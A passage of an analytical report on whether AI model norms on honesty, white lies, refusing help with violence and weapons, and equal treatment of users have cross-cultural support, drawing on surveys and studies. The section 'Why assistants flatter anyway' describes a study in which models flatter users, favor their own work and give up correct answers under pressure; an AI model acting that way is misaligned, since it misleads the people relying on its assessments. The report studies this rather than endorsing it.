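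Erut doubts the earlier rankings because the researchers compared average scores without checking whether the differences could be due to chance. The Japanese results support this doubt. The older Japanese study ranked falsity first, but in Erut's data Japan was the only country where disbelief mattered more than falsity.

The weight of disbelief may be too low, because Jason's story is a poor test of it. Jason woke with a slight stomachache, so he may have half believed that he was sick. That may be why most populations rated his story almost as innocent as Lana's.

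Erut also asked whether each speaker had done something bad. Intent again had the most weight (1.63), followed by falsity (0.80), while disbelief had none (−0.06). The pattern was similar across populations, although isiZulu speakers in South Africa gave falsity almost as much weight as intent. People in very different countries therefore roughly agree that it is bad to try to mislead someone, especially with a false statement.

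A speaker can also mislead someone without saying anything false. In one of Reins and colleagues' stories, Emma buys a house with her inheritance and later wins the lottery. When an acquaintance asks how she could afford the house, Emma replies that winning the lottery lets people buy the houses they have dreamed of. Her reply is true, but the acquaintance draws the wrong conclusion. Participants in Russia and Britain mostly agreed that people lie when they deceive through what they imply, take for granted or show in a photograph, though they were less sure about loose hints like Emma's. Russians living in Moscow gave somewhat lower ratings than the British, but the pattern was very similar.

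An assistant could deceive a user without saying anything false. Suppose a user asks whether a car is reliable, and the assistant mentions only that it won a design award. That may be true, but it misleads the user. A rule that banned only false statements would allow this.

### Innocent errors and failed predictions

Some peoples apply the word "lie" more widely. In *On trying and lying*, Danziger (2010) studied the Mopan Maya of eastern Central America, who interpret what people say without considering the speaker's intentions. According to Erut's account of the research, a Mopan speaker who says it is Tuesday when it is Wednesday has lied, even if he believed it was Tuesday. However, a speaker who tries to deceive someone but happens to say something true has not lied.

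Erut and two colleagues found another exception among the Shuar and Achuar, neighboring peoples of the Ecuadorian Amazon. In one story, a doctor examines a sick girl and tells her parents she will die within six months, but a year later she is still alive. The researchers estimated that about 90 percent of Shuar-Achuar participants would say the doctor had lied. Only about 30 percent would say the same of a man who promised to attend a meeting but was stopped by a flooded river. None of the thirteen other populations surveyed, including other Ecuadorians, drew this sharp distinction.

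The researchers varied the stories to find the cause, which turned out to be that the speaker had made a prediction. When a man said he was sure it would rain the next day and it did not, almost everyone called him a liar. Whether the outcome was death or toothache made little difference, nor did the speaker's expertise or whether he was Shuar. Participants judged a shaman as harshly as a doctor.

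Erut suggests that the Shuar and Achuar expect people to state as fact only what they know. They generally think the future is hidden, though some people can glimpse it in dreams or visions, so someone whose confident prediction fails spoke without knowing. A promise is different because it states what the speaker intends to do, and the intention can be sincere even if a flood prevents the speaker from carrying it out. This explanation is plausible but untested. In several of the stories, most participants said both that the speaker had lied and that he believed what he said, so they were not simply accusing him of bad faith.

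These exceptions are relevant to assistants, which often state falsehoods confidently, with no apparent aim to deceive. Most American users would call this an error, but a Mopan user might call it a lie. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because when Erut asked whether a speaker had "told a lie" instead of whether the speaker had "lied", falsity mattered slightly more than intent across the whole sample.

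The Mopan and Shuar-Achuar cases show that the concept of lying varies, but they do little to support critics of exported values, because a user with one of these broader concepts would want a stricter assistant. A developer could partly satisfy that user by making its assistant more accurate and having it say "The forecast gives a 70 percent chance of rain" instead of "It will rain." Erut did not test hedged predictions, but if the explanation is right, the Shuar and Achuar should find them acceptable.

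### How much evidence a claim needs

Philosophers disagree about what entitles someone to state a thing as fact. Some think the statement must at least be true, and others think good reasons are enough. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, put the question to 1,091 people in those three countries.

In one experiment, Bob has good reason to think that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has recently switched to a German one. Most participants thought Bob should still say that she drives an American car: 80 percent in the United States, 75 percent in Germany and 83 percent in Japan. In the other experiment, a traveler asks Carlos which gate the Paris flight leaves from. At least 96 percent in each country approved of his answer if he had found the gate on the departures list, but if he was following a hunch, 12 percent of Americans,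 7 percent of Germans and 2 percent of Japanese approved.

Turri had reached a different conclusion about truth in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, a reply to earlier studies, including one by Kneer. In his experiment, Maria owns too many watches to remember and keeps a very accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she owns a particular Rolex, which the inventory lists. When the inventory was right, 93 percent of participants thought she should tell the guest she owned the watch, compared with only 19 percent when the inventory was wrong. Turri also argues that the earlier studies had faults, such as changing several details of a story at once, so nobody could tell which one had changed people's answers.

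Bob and Maria are in much the same position, yet most people approve of Bob's false statement and disapprove of Maria's. Participants may be answering different questions. They know that the inventory is wrong, so they may think Maria should not make the statement, even though she should given what she knows. Turri's second experiment shows how much the wording matters. When participants were asked whether Maria's evidence "does" or "does not" justify her in making the false claim, 40 percent said that it does. When the choices were "actually does" and "only seems to", 10 percent chose "actually does".

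A developer does not need to settle this dispute before forbidding its assistant to state hunches as fact. A few philosophers think that people may assert whatever they believe, but very few of Kneer's participants approved of Carlos asserting his hunch. Kneer warns that it is too early to call the requirement of good reasons universal, since researchers still need to test it in small-scale societies. The Shuar-Achuar results suggest that at least one such society expects even more of a speaker.

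Both requirements resemble rules proposed by the British philosopher Paul Grice, who thought that conversation works because listeners expect speakers to follow certain maxims. In *De-Maxim-izing Quality*, Gunlogson quotes Grice's maxim of quality, which is that speakers should try to make their contribution true. Its two parts are "Do not say what you believe to be false" and "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

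Critics call this picture of conversation Western because it focuses on what an individual speaker believes and intends. The Mopan are their best example. In *"Western" Grice?*, Meibauer replies that the ban on saying what one believes to be false can be universal even though societies differ in how they treat lying. This is reasonable if the ban is a minimum requirement. A society can expect people not to say what they disbelieve, and also blame them for honest mistakes or excuse lies told out of politeness.

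But if a maxim is compatible with that much variation, an assistant cannot use it to decide when politeness excuses saying something false. A Chinese host and a Canadian host might both follow Grice's maxim in most conversations and still disagree about whether to praise a guest's bad singing.

### Lies that people accept

Erut's thesis collects several ethnographic accounts of accepted lying. Susan Blum found that people in contemporary China accept some false statements made out of politeness or in business, particularly when owners deal with foreign clients. Penelope Brown reported that Tzeltal-speaking adults in Mexico often lie to small children, to control their behavior and to teach them not to be gullible. Michael Gilsenan described Lebanese men who gain status by fooling a listener and then revealing the truth. Americans accept some lies too. Their law punishes witnesses who lie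 under oath but lets police lie to suspects during interrogation.

People can recognize a statement as a lie and still find it acceptable. Erut cites a comparison in which Chinese participants were quicker than Americans to call a false statement a lie, but less inclined to condemn it.

Modesty is the best-studied example. In *When Honesty Meets Modesty*, Ma, Chen and Yik (2026) told 97 children and 49 college students in a Chinese city about two people who had each answered two of four test questions correctly. In one story, everyone else had answered all four correctly. One of the two admitted the low score, and the other claimed a perfect one. Almost all the children and 88 percent of the adults thought the truth-teller deserved more praise.

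In the other story, everyone else had answered all four questions wrong. One of the two truthfully reported two correct answers, while the other modestly claimed none. This time 69 percent of the children, but only 51 percent of the adults, thought the truth-teller deserved more praise. Of the adults, 37 percent thought other people would like the truth-teller more, though with so few adults, the difference from an even split could be due to chance.

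On most other questions, participants still favored the truth-teller over the modest liar. For example, they tended to see the truth-teller as warmer and more competent. The preference was weaker among those who recognized the lie as modest. They still valued honesty but weighed it against modesty, which they had also learned to value.

Earlier experiments compared children in China, Taiwan and Canada. As Chinese and Taiwanese children grew older, they increasingly approved of a child who did a good deed and then denied it. Canadian children disapproved at every age. But Chinese and Canadian children both condemned lies that hid a misdeed.

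Both Asians and Westerners tell white lies. In one set of surveys, 83 percent of parents in Singapore, 71 percent in China and 67 percent in the United States admitted telling their children white lies, such as praising bad piano playing. *Cultural Differences in Children's White Lie-Telling Behaviour* compared English-speaking, Chinese and Russian Canadians aged four and five in situations that called for politeness, and found no difference in how often they told white lies. All the children lived in Canada, so the finding is only weak evidence about children in China or Russia.

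American adults can also judge children harshly for telling blunt truths. Scimex's *Inconvenient truth-tellers* describes an experiment in which 267 adults in the northeastern United States watched videos of children being honest or lying, sometimes to be polite and sometimes to protect someone else. One of the researchers concluded that children get conflicting messages, because adults tell them that lying is wrong but sometimes see honesty as unkind.

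### Is this poem good?

Suppose a user has written a poem about her grandmother. Most of it consists of phrases that readers have met many times before, but one image, of a kettle nobody fills any more, is striking. She asks an assistant, "Is it good?" Four different rules might govern the answer:

- **No deception that exploits the user.** The assistant may not call the poem brilliant in order to sell her an editing service.
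- **No unsupported claims.** It may not tell her that a magazine would publish the poem unless it has a good reason to think so.
- **No white lies.** It may not call the poem wonderful just to please her.
- **Full frankness.** It must tell her everything it thinks is wrong with the poem, whether or not she wants to know.

People call all of these "honesty", but the evidence for them differs greatly.

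The ban on exploitative deception has the broadest support. In all the populations Erut analyzed, people judged that a speaker had done something bad mainly because the speaker intended to deceive. People who accept polite or protective lies can still reject this kind, because it works against the listener. The ban also easily passes the justifiable test. A Hindu, a Kantian and a shopkeeper would all have reasons to object to an assistant that flatters people for money, and so would a utilitarian who approves of lies that do more good than harm.

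The ban on deceiving users does not strictly pass the attested test. Curry and colleagues did not look for honesty in their 60 societies, and Blum's account of Chinese business suggests that some people accept deceiving customers. But people who accept this may still not want to be deceived when they are the customer, and an assistant's user is always in the customer's position. Governments in every region outlaw fraud, which is some evidence of agreement, but fraud laws usually cover only deception for gain and omit many smaller manipulations.

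The rule also keeps more of its support than most rules do when it is made specific. Some cases are borderline, such as an assistant that exaggerates its enthusiasm so that users will keep talking to it. But the rule seldom conflicts with kindness, because lying to take advantage of someone is unkind.

**Unsupported claims.** The evidence is good but narrow. Americans, Germans and Japanese almost all rejected Carlos's hunch, and the Shuar and Achuar seem to expect even more. People in these places might still disagree about what counts as support. A Shuar man may consider a vision good evidence, while an assistant that relied on published research would not count it as such. The rule is therefore more widely acceptable if it requires the assistant to say what its claim is based on, so that users can judge for themselves.

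This rule restricts criticism as well as praise. An assistant may have no better evidence that editors would reject the poem than that they would accept it. It can point out that a phrase is common, but it should not present its own taste as the literary world's opinion.

**White lies.** A ban on white lies would probably fail the endorsed test as a rule for people. The Chinese adults split evenly on whether to praise a modest liar or a truth-teller, and most parents surveyed in three countries admitted telling white lies. In most of the populations Erut studied, Sam's compliment to his hostess ranked as the clearest lie after Moe's. But Sam did not expect her to believe him, and people judged a speaker's wrongdoing mostly by whether he meant to deceive.

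The poem is a harder case than Sam's party because the same kind words do more harm when somebody relies on them. The hostess was not asking for information, but the poet may be deciding whether to enter a competition. If she believes the compliment, she could spend money on entry fees or humiliate herself in front of strangers.

Full frankness has the weakest support of the four rules. The studies of politeness in China, Canada and the United States contain no evidence that people expect one another to volunteer every criticism. An assistant can also avoid deceiving the user without being fully frank. For example, if the user asks only for help with spelling, the assistant can correct the spelling without commenting on any clichés.

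The assistant has less freedom in what to leave out when the user asks directly what it thinks of her poem. If it praises only the kettle, she will probably infer that it likes the whole poem. It can avoid this by saying that the kettle is the best thing in the poem and that most of the other lines use familiar phrases. That answer is tactful and leaves out a good deal, but it does not mislead her. OpenAI's rule permits politeness but forbids flattery that works against the user's interest, so it supports roughly this kind of answer.

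### Should an assistant be more honest than a friend?

A ban on white lies may suit assistants even if it does not suit people, because people consult assistants largely to find things out. We forgive a friend who praises our bad poem, but we would be annoyed if an editor we had paid to assess it did the same.

In *Lying as a violation of Grice's first maxim of quality*, the philosopher Don Fallis recalls his earlier proposal that a person lies when he says something he believes is false and also believes that Grice's rule against doing so is in effect. An actor on stage is not lying, because nobody expects the rule to apply there. People at a dinner party may relax it for compliments. The rule is normally in effect when someone asks an assistant for information, but not when the user has asked the assistant to play a pirate.

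Friends also have reasons for white lies that assistants lack. A friend's compliment can express affection, and the poet can discount it because she knows the friend. *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict* cites research showing that children tell more white lies to adults they know than to adults they don't, which suggests that these lies are partly meant to protect relationships. An assistant that praises every poem has no such relationship to protect. Its praise also becomes worthless, because a gifted poet hears the same thing as everyone else.

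This argument does not depend on Western premises. In Varshney's account of dharma, duties can vary with a person's role, so the doctor may lie to a frightened patient. By the same reasoning, a source of information could have a stricter duty of honesty than a friend has.

However, someone has to decide what an assistant's role is. Majorities in Meta's 2023 forum wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship, and some users want encouragement more than assessment. A developer that bans white lies on the grounds that assistants exist to inform has imposed its own view of what assistants are for. The role argument is therefore strong when a user asks for an evaluation, but weaker when a lonely user shares a poem for company.

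Users can resolve much of this themselves. Suppose the poet says, "I know it isn't good. Just cheer me on." Encouragement then doesn't deceive her, because she has asked for it. This is a good reason to make the ban on white lies a default that users can change. The ban on exploiting users should be fixed, at least for the businesses that deploy an assistant, because they could otherwise switch it off for their own benefit.

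A default should also protect the person who is less able to correct a mistake. A user who wanted criticism may never find out that the praise they received was false, while someone who wanted comfort will notice candid criticism at once and can ask for a gentler tone. This favors candor as the default even in places where people are fond of white lies, as long as the assistant is polite.

### Why assistants flatter anyway

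Forbidding flattery does not stop a model from learning it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One received no special instructions, and another was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The other two were told to be agreeable, one of them at the expense of the facts.

The researchers asked each version to comment on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user such as "I wrote" or "I really like". In 80 percent of the cases where one set of comments was more positive than the other, the ordinary version gave the more positive comments when the user claimed to have written the work. The figure was 95 percent when the user claimed to like the work. The accuracy-first version did better but still favored the user's own work 64 percent of the time. The poet might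 therefore get a more honest opinion if she pretended that somebody else had written the poem.

Agreeableness also made the model less reliable. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the accuracy-first version ended up with the right answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version and 9 percent for the most agreeable one.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 Americans discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-first version 3.7 for respect on average, compared with 4.5 for the most agreeable version. They also found the accuracy-first version less satisfying than any of the others and trusted it less than the ordinary version. Making the ordinary version more agreeable did not improve its ratings, perhaps because it was already agreeable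 enough.

In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with the model's help. Their writing improved by about the same amount whichever version they used, including the accuracy-first one. That weakens one practical argument for candor, although the emails were complaints about headphones and noisy neighbors, which may have been too easy to show a difference.

These ratings do not prove that people prefer falsehood to truth. The researchers measured accuracy and approval on different sets of tasks, and participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone more than its disagreement. If so, a developer could make the assistant warmer without making it less truthful. But if people mind being contradicted however kindly the assistant does it, honesty will always lower approval somewhat. To find out, researchers would have to vary warmth and agreement separately, both in the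 United States and elsewhere, since people used to more indirect criticism might react differently.

The results complicate the endorsed test because people can sincerely ask for a truthful assistant and then give higher marks to one that agrees with them. They also complicate the export claim. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings, so an assistant may flatter users even though its developer's published rules forbid it. Those users then receive a habit the model learned from other people's approval rather than the company's stated values.

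## Refusing to help with killing and mass harm

An assistant that never lies could still help a murderer by giving accurate information about poisons. Developers therefore also tell assistants to refuse some requests. Many of these refusals are fixed limits, so it matters more whether people elsewhere could accept them.

Every known society restricts killing, but societies differ over whom the restriction protects and what excuses breaking it. For example, one society may treat a man who kills to avenge his brother as a murderer, while another may see the killing as his family duty.

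### One death to save five

Psychologists have studied exceptions to the ban on killing mostly through the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a footbridge into its path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but Americans find pushing the man much less acceptable. Two differences might explain this. Pushing the man takes the pusher's own strength, which psychologists call personal force. The pusher also needs the trolley to hit the man, so psychologists call his death intended, while they call the worker's death unintended because it is a side effect of diverting the trolley.

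*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago et al., 2022) tested whether force and intention matter outside the West. In 45 countries, 27,502 people completed the survey. Each read one version of the trolley story and a matching story about a speedboat, and rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). In all three clusters of countries (Western, Eastern and Southern), people found a sacrifice less acceptable if it required personal force, and also if the death was the means of saving the others.

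In Western countries, force also lowered the ratings more when the death was intended. Elsewhere, the evidence for this combined effect was mostly inconclusive. The main analysis for the Southern cluster had only 690 of the planned 1,800 participants, so it could easily have missed the effect.

The researchers excluded 81 percent of participants from the main analysis, many of them because they already knew the trolley problem, but force and intention still mattered when the researchers included everyone. A more serious limitation is that the participants were mostly young, educated internet users, with an average age of 26. Bago and colleagues point out that their effects are universal only among the cultures they tested. The University of Waikato was less careful in its press release, *Evaluating the morality of actions found to be culturally universal* (2022), which reports that the researchers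 observed no cultural variation.

Other studies have found that people vary considerably in how acceptable they find sacrificing one person to save several. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analyzed 70,000 responses to three dilemmas. People in every country ranked the dilemmas in the same order, but *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports that people in Eastern countries were significantly less willing than Westerners to accept a sacrifice. Small-scale societies also differ from one another. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that indigenous people in a remote valley in Papua were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person for several, while *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance among horticulturalists in Nicaragua.

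People in very different countries therefore seem to agree about what makes a killing worse, but not about when killing is permissible. Their shared judgment may also lead them to underrate the harm an assistant can do, because an assistant uses no force itself and only supplies information to the person who does the killing. If people judge a death caused by a switch more leniently than one caused by a push, they may be even more lenient toward a helper who was never at the scene.

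### Poisoned wells and distant victims

The trolley studies concern people who kill to save others. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) asked 322 people in ten societies about more ordinary wrongs. Participants included Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa, and residents of Los Angeles. They heard about someone who hit another person, stole a bag, broke a food taboo or poisoned a village well. In some versions the person acted deliberately or had a motive, and in others the person acted by accident or had a reason not to do it.

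On average, participants judged the poisoning most harshly. Intent also mattered on average, multiplying the odds of a harsher judgment of the poisoning by seven. But intent made little or no difference to how the Hadza, the Yasawans and the Himba of Namibia judged the poisoning. With only about 32 participants per society, the researchers could have missed a modest effect in any one of them, but they are unlikely to have missed one as large as they found in Los Angeles.

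This disagreement matters when a user asks an assistant for dangerous details and says they are for a novel, which the assistant usually can't check. People in Los Angeles give an innocent purpose a lot of weight when they assign blame. A developer that withholds the details whatever the user's purpose gives more weight to the possible result, as the Yasawans did. Blaming someone afterward is different from deciding beforehand what to allow, and Californians also take precautions that don't depend on anyone's intent, such as locking up poisons. Still, a strict refusal doesn't depend on a peculiarly Western idea of guilt.

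The researchers also described a man who hit a weak person, believing this was a praiseworthy way to toughen him up. No society treated his sincere belief as an excuse. When an assistant refuses to help a user who is convinced that his victims deserve to suffer, it is following a judgment that people in all ten societies shared.

Distance does soften people's judgments. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked 237 adults about seven wrongs, including theft, wife-beating and rape. In every society, people judged the wrongs less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. In four of the seven societies, they were also more lenient if a local authority had said the act was "not bad". *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* found similar levels of the same leniency in Seoul and Los Angeles.

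People did not consider the distant wrongs acceptable, and none of the seven stories involved a killing, so distance might matter less for a massacre. But if distance matters at all, public opinion is an unreliable guide to what an assistant should refuse, because a user in one country can ask for help hurting people in another, and most people in a survey would live far from the victims.

### Refusing to help with weapons of mass killing

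Under a first, narrow rule, an assistant refuses to help anyone make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The attested test is of little use here, because hardly any societies in the ethnographic record could have made such weapons. The agreed test is much more informative.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The UN disarmament office's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) counts 189 member states, while *Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the peace research institute SIPRI, counts 190. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the treaty without ratifying it, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. China joined in 1984, and its foreign ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) repeats the country's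 support for banning all weapons of mass destruction. The treaty has stronger agreement than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had in 1948, since far more states have joined and it is legally binding.

The treaty restrains governments, but an assistant mostly deals with private users, so the UN Security Council's Resolution 1540 of 2004 is more relevant. It requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups and individuals to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw assisting such attempts. A rule that AI assistants must not help with these attempts would be almost the same. But the Council has only fifteen members, so most countries are bound by a resolution they did not vote on.

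Enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention is weak. The Security Council can investigate suspected violations, but the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance* notes that nobody has ever invoked this power, and any of the five permanent members could veto an investigation. According to SIPRI, talks on strengthening the treaty were in procedural deadlock at the end of 2025. These failures to enforce the norm don't show that governments reject it. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program after joining the treaty, but it kept the program secret and never claimed a right to it.

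Agreement about nuclear weapons is narrower. Nine countries have them, and an engineer who maintains French warheads is doing lawful work that many French voters support. Governments agree that private individuals must not have nuclear weapons, but they disagree about whether any country may. A public assistant can still refuse to help anyone with nuclear weapons, because it cannot tell the engineer from an impostor.

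The harder problem is making the rule specific. The Biological Weapons Convention bans microbes only in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may therefore begin with some of the same questions. The treaty also calls on countries to support the "fullest possible exchange" of scientific information for peaceful uses. An assistant that refused every question about dangerous diseases would deny a doctor in Bangladesh this kind of information. The rule keeps its broad support only if the assistant still answers questions about treatment, prevention and ordinary biology.

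### National lists of AI risks

Governments have begun to name weapons among the dangers of AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists four catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code is voluntary, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that companies can use it to show that they comply with binding law.

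China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns of a loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to China Daily, it warns that models may learn some of this from their broad training data. The framework also calls for ultimate human control of AI.

The United States has no single equivalent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that one American document describes the characteristics of trustworthy AI without prescribing specific risks. But the Frontier Model Forum, an association of mostly American AI companies, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks its members agree on. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, counts expert-level help in creating such weapons as a catastrophic risk.

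Weapons appear on all the lists, so the three powers agree on this risk even though they regulate AI very differently. The lists differ more on risks further removed from mass death. The Chinese framework, for instance, also includes the risk that AI will disturb the "traditional social order", which is not among the four European categories.

Not all companies act on that agreement. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores nine developers on weapons risk, partly by testing whether their models refuse direct requests for help. Higher scores are safer. In September 2026, the American developers Anthropic and Meta scored 85.7 and 37.5, and the Chinese developers Z.ai and DeepSeek scored 62.8 and 29.2. The French company Mistral came last with 9.4, although Europe has one of the clearest official lists. The gaps within the United States and within China suggest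 that a company's own choices matter more than its national culture.

### What users in eight countries find most harmful

The closest thing to a test of endorsement comes from research on social media. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each participant considered 33 of 66 types of harmful post and said, for each type, how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it at once. The researchers averaged the two amounts after adjusting for currencies and for people who named very large sums.

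In every country, most of the six worst types of post involved harm on a mass scale, a category that includes terrorism. Countries agreed most about the worst and mildest types and disagreed about those in between. Part of this pattern follows from how the combined ranking is calculated, because a type of post can come near the top only if most countries put it there. The agreement about terrorism is still informative, since the method did not force eight countries to put the same kind of harm at the top.

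The survey asked about posts that people might see, while an assistant's help with a weapon is usually private. Still, people who want heavy fines for promoting terrorism are unlikely to want an assistant to help with terrorism.

The rule against helping with weapons of mass killing also passes the justifiable test easily. A pacifist will accept it, and so will a nationalist who approves of killing enemies, because an epidemic started as a weapon can spread to his own people.

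### Refusing to help with unlawful violence

A broader rule has the assistant refuse to help with any unlawful violence. It covers most murders, beatings and kidnappings, and few people would object to those refusals. The word "unlawful" is a problem, though, because it lets governments decide which violence an assistant may help with.

Self-defense causes the least trouble. In all ten societies that Barrett and colleagues studied, people judged a man in a story much less harshly if he hit someone who was attacking him, and in Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village they praised him. But people who excuse a blow may disagree about killing a burglar, or about striking first when an attack seems certain. An assistant can avoid much of this disagreement by explaining how to get away, where to find help and what the local law allows, without planning anyone's injury.

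Armed resistance is a much harder case. The African National Congress broke South African law when it took up arms against apartheid, and Americans celebrate a revolution that was illegal under British law. In 1982 a UN General Assembly resolution reaffirmed the legitimacy of struggles against colonial rule and foreign occupation "by all available means, including armed struggle". The United States and several of its allies voted against it. This norm therefore fails the agreed test in the very cases where users would feel most wronged by a refusal.

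No policy a developer can choose is neutral between a government and the rebels fighting it. If its assistant helps the government's soldiers plan operations but refuses the rebels, the developer sides with the government. If the assistant refuses both, it treats them alike, but the refusal may hurt the rebels more because the army has its own experts. If the developer judges each cause on its merits, a company in California decides which revolutions deserve support. Refusing both sides seems the least bad choice for a public assistant, mainly because it cannot check what either side tells it. Rebels can reasonably object, and the developer should not tell them that the rule is universally accepted.

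The law can also permit too much. Governments carried out the worst massacres of the twentieth century, sometimes with the approval of their own courts. Fessler and colleagues warn that deference to authority can contribute to genocide, and in four of the societies they studied, an authority's approval made a wrong seem less bad. An assistant that checked only whether violence was lawful would show the same deference. It needs a further limit, such as refusing to help anyone attack civilians, even where local law allows it.

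### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute over military use has already led to a lawsuit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that its model Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The US government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

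The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the appeals court's majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

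The government objects to a private company setting rules for people who did not choose them, an objection that resembles one part of the export claim. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they cannot remove Anthropic's executives. But a company that must supply its product for every lawful purpose loses the freedom to refuse that we normally allow a doctor or an engineer. A government can usually find another supplier, and voters learn about many military decisions only years later, if at all. These are good reasons to let a company state its limits openly and lose the contract, but weaker reasons to let it change a model that soldiers already depend on.

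Neither of Anthropic's conditions is a good candidate for a universal norm. The surveillance condition protected Americans, so a user in Lahore gained nothing from it. The autonomous weapons condition has wider appeal, but governments have argued about such weapons at the UN for over a decade. If American companies help the American military while refusing its rivals, people in other countries can fairly call the resulting norm national.

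### Refusing anything that might harm

The broadest rule is to refuse whatever might cause harm. Almost anything might, including a kitchen knife, a strict diet or a tobacco company's business plan. Refusing can cause harm too. A nurse who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous probably wants to prevent a death, and refusing to answer makes a mistake more likely. People who believe in a duty to help others therefore have a reason to reject the rule, as do people who value their own freedom. Some PRISM respondents saw even the narrower guardrails of existing assistants as censorship.

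People also disagree about what counts as serious harm. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 18 of the 66 types of post had a gap of at least 33 places between the countries that ranked them highest and lowest, including firearm sales, with a gap of 36. Countries disagreed most overall about marijuana sales, which Vietnamese and Indonesian participants considered relatively serious but Brazilians and Americans did not.

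The countries that Jiang and colleagues studied had broadly similar priorities, with some large exceptions. The correlation between any two countries' rankings was at least 0.63, and it reached 0.89 for India and the Philippines, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Jiang and colleagues conclude that platforms should not apply a single set of rules worldwide, but their results suggest the more modest conclusion that platforms should use common rules for the worst harms and local rules for the exceptions.

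Researchers at Cohere have applied a similar distinction to training. In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha and colleagues had speakers of eight languages write harmful requests and label each one as global or local. People almost anywhere would recognize a global harm, while only someone who knows a particular culture or its history would recognize a local one. For example, a slogan that seems innocent in San Francisco might call for an attack on a minority in the town where it originated.

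With local harms, developers risk imposing too few rules because they don't recognize the threat, though critics of exported values usually complain about too many foreign ones. The people most at risk from the slogan would want the assistant to refuse to print it on leaflets, and they would hardly mind that a foreign company had made the rule. Marijuana is a different kind of local disagreement, since everyone understands what the seller is offering but people disagree about whether it is wrong. Asking people who live there can teach a developer about the slogan, but would only confirm the disagreement about marijuana.

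## Treating all users alike

An assistant that refuses all the right requests can still serve some users worse than others. Suppose two software engineers in Chennai with the same experience each ask how large a raise to request. One mentions that she is a Dalit, from the castes that other Indians long treated as untouchable, and the assistant suggests a smaller raise to her. The norm of equal treatment holds that an assistant should serve users equally well and with equal respect, whatever their sex, religion, caste, nationality or other group.

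OpenAI's 2025 rules don't let businesses override fairness, so its models should disobey a business that tells them to give Dalits or women worse service. A model must not favor anyone based on demographic traits unless the law or the context requires it, as with age limits. In OpenAI's example, a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem under the names Mike and Maria, and the model should give both five out of five.

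Support for this norm is mixed. Nearly every government has joined treaties against discrimination, but the search through 60 societies found far more approval of helping family than of dividing things fairly. People who praise loyalty to their own group may see nothing wrong with treating outsiders less well.

### Dividing money between one's own group and strangers

In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured how strongly people favor their own group. Gallup surveyed about 64,000 people in 60 countries for the study in 2020 and early 2021. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine that they had earned $1,000, or a comparable sum in local money, and had to divide all of it between two people with the same standard of living. One was a stranger from the respondent's country, and the other was a relative, a friend, a neighbor, or someone of the same religion or ethnic background.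 Interviewers also asked them to divide the money between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world.

On average, respondents gave 63 percent of the money to the person closer to them. In the researchers' simplest model, people divide money in proportion to how much they care about each recipient, so a 63 percent share corresponds to caring about 1.7 times as much about the closer person. But half of all decisions were equal splits, and about a quarter of respondents split the money equally every time.

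Respondents favored relatives most and people of their own religion or ethnicity much less. This helps the case for the norm that assistants should not favor users by religion or ethnicity, since that norm does not concern relatives. A norm against favoritism by nationality is harder to defend, because respondents favored compatriots over foreigners fairly strongly.

Half of the respondents were instead asked what they thought was morally right. Their answers were almost the same, with the closer person's share 0.6 percentage points lower. So most people who favor their own group seem to think that doing so is right, or at least permissible, rather than a weakness.

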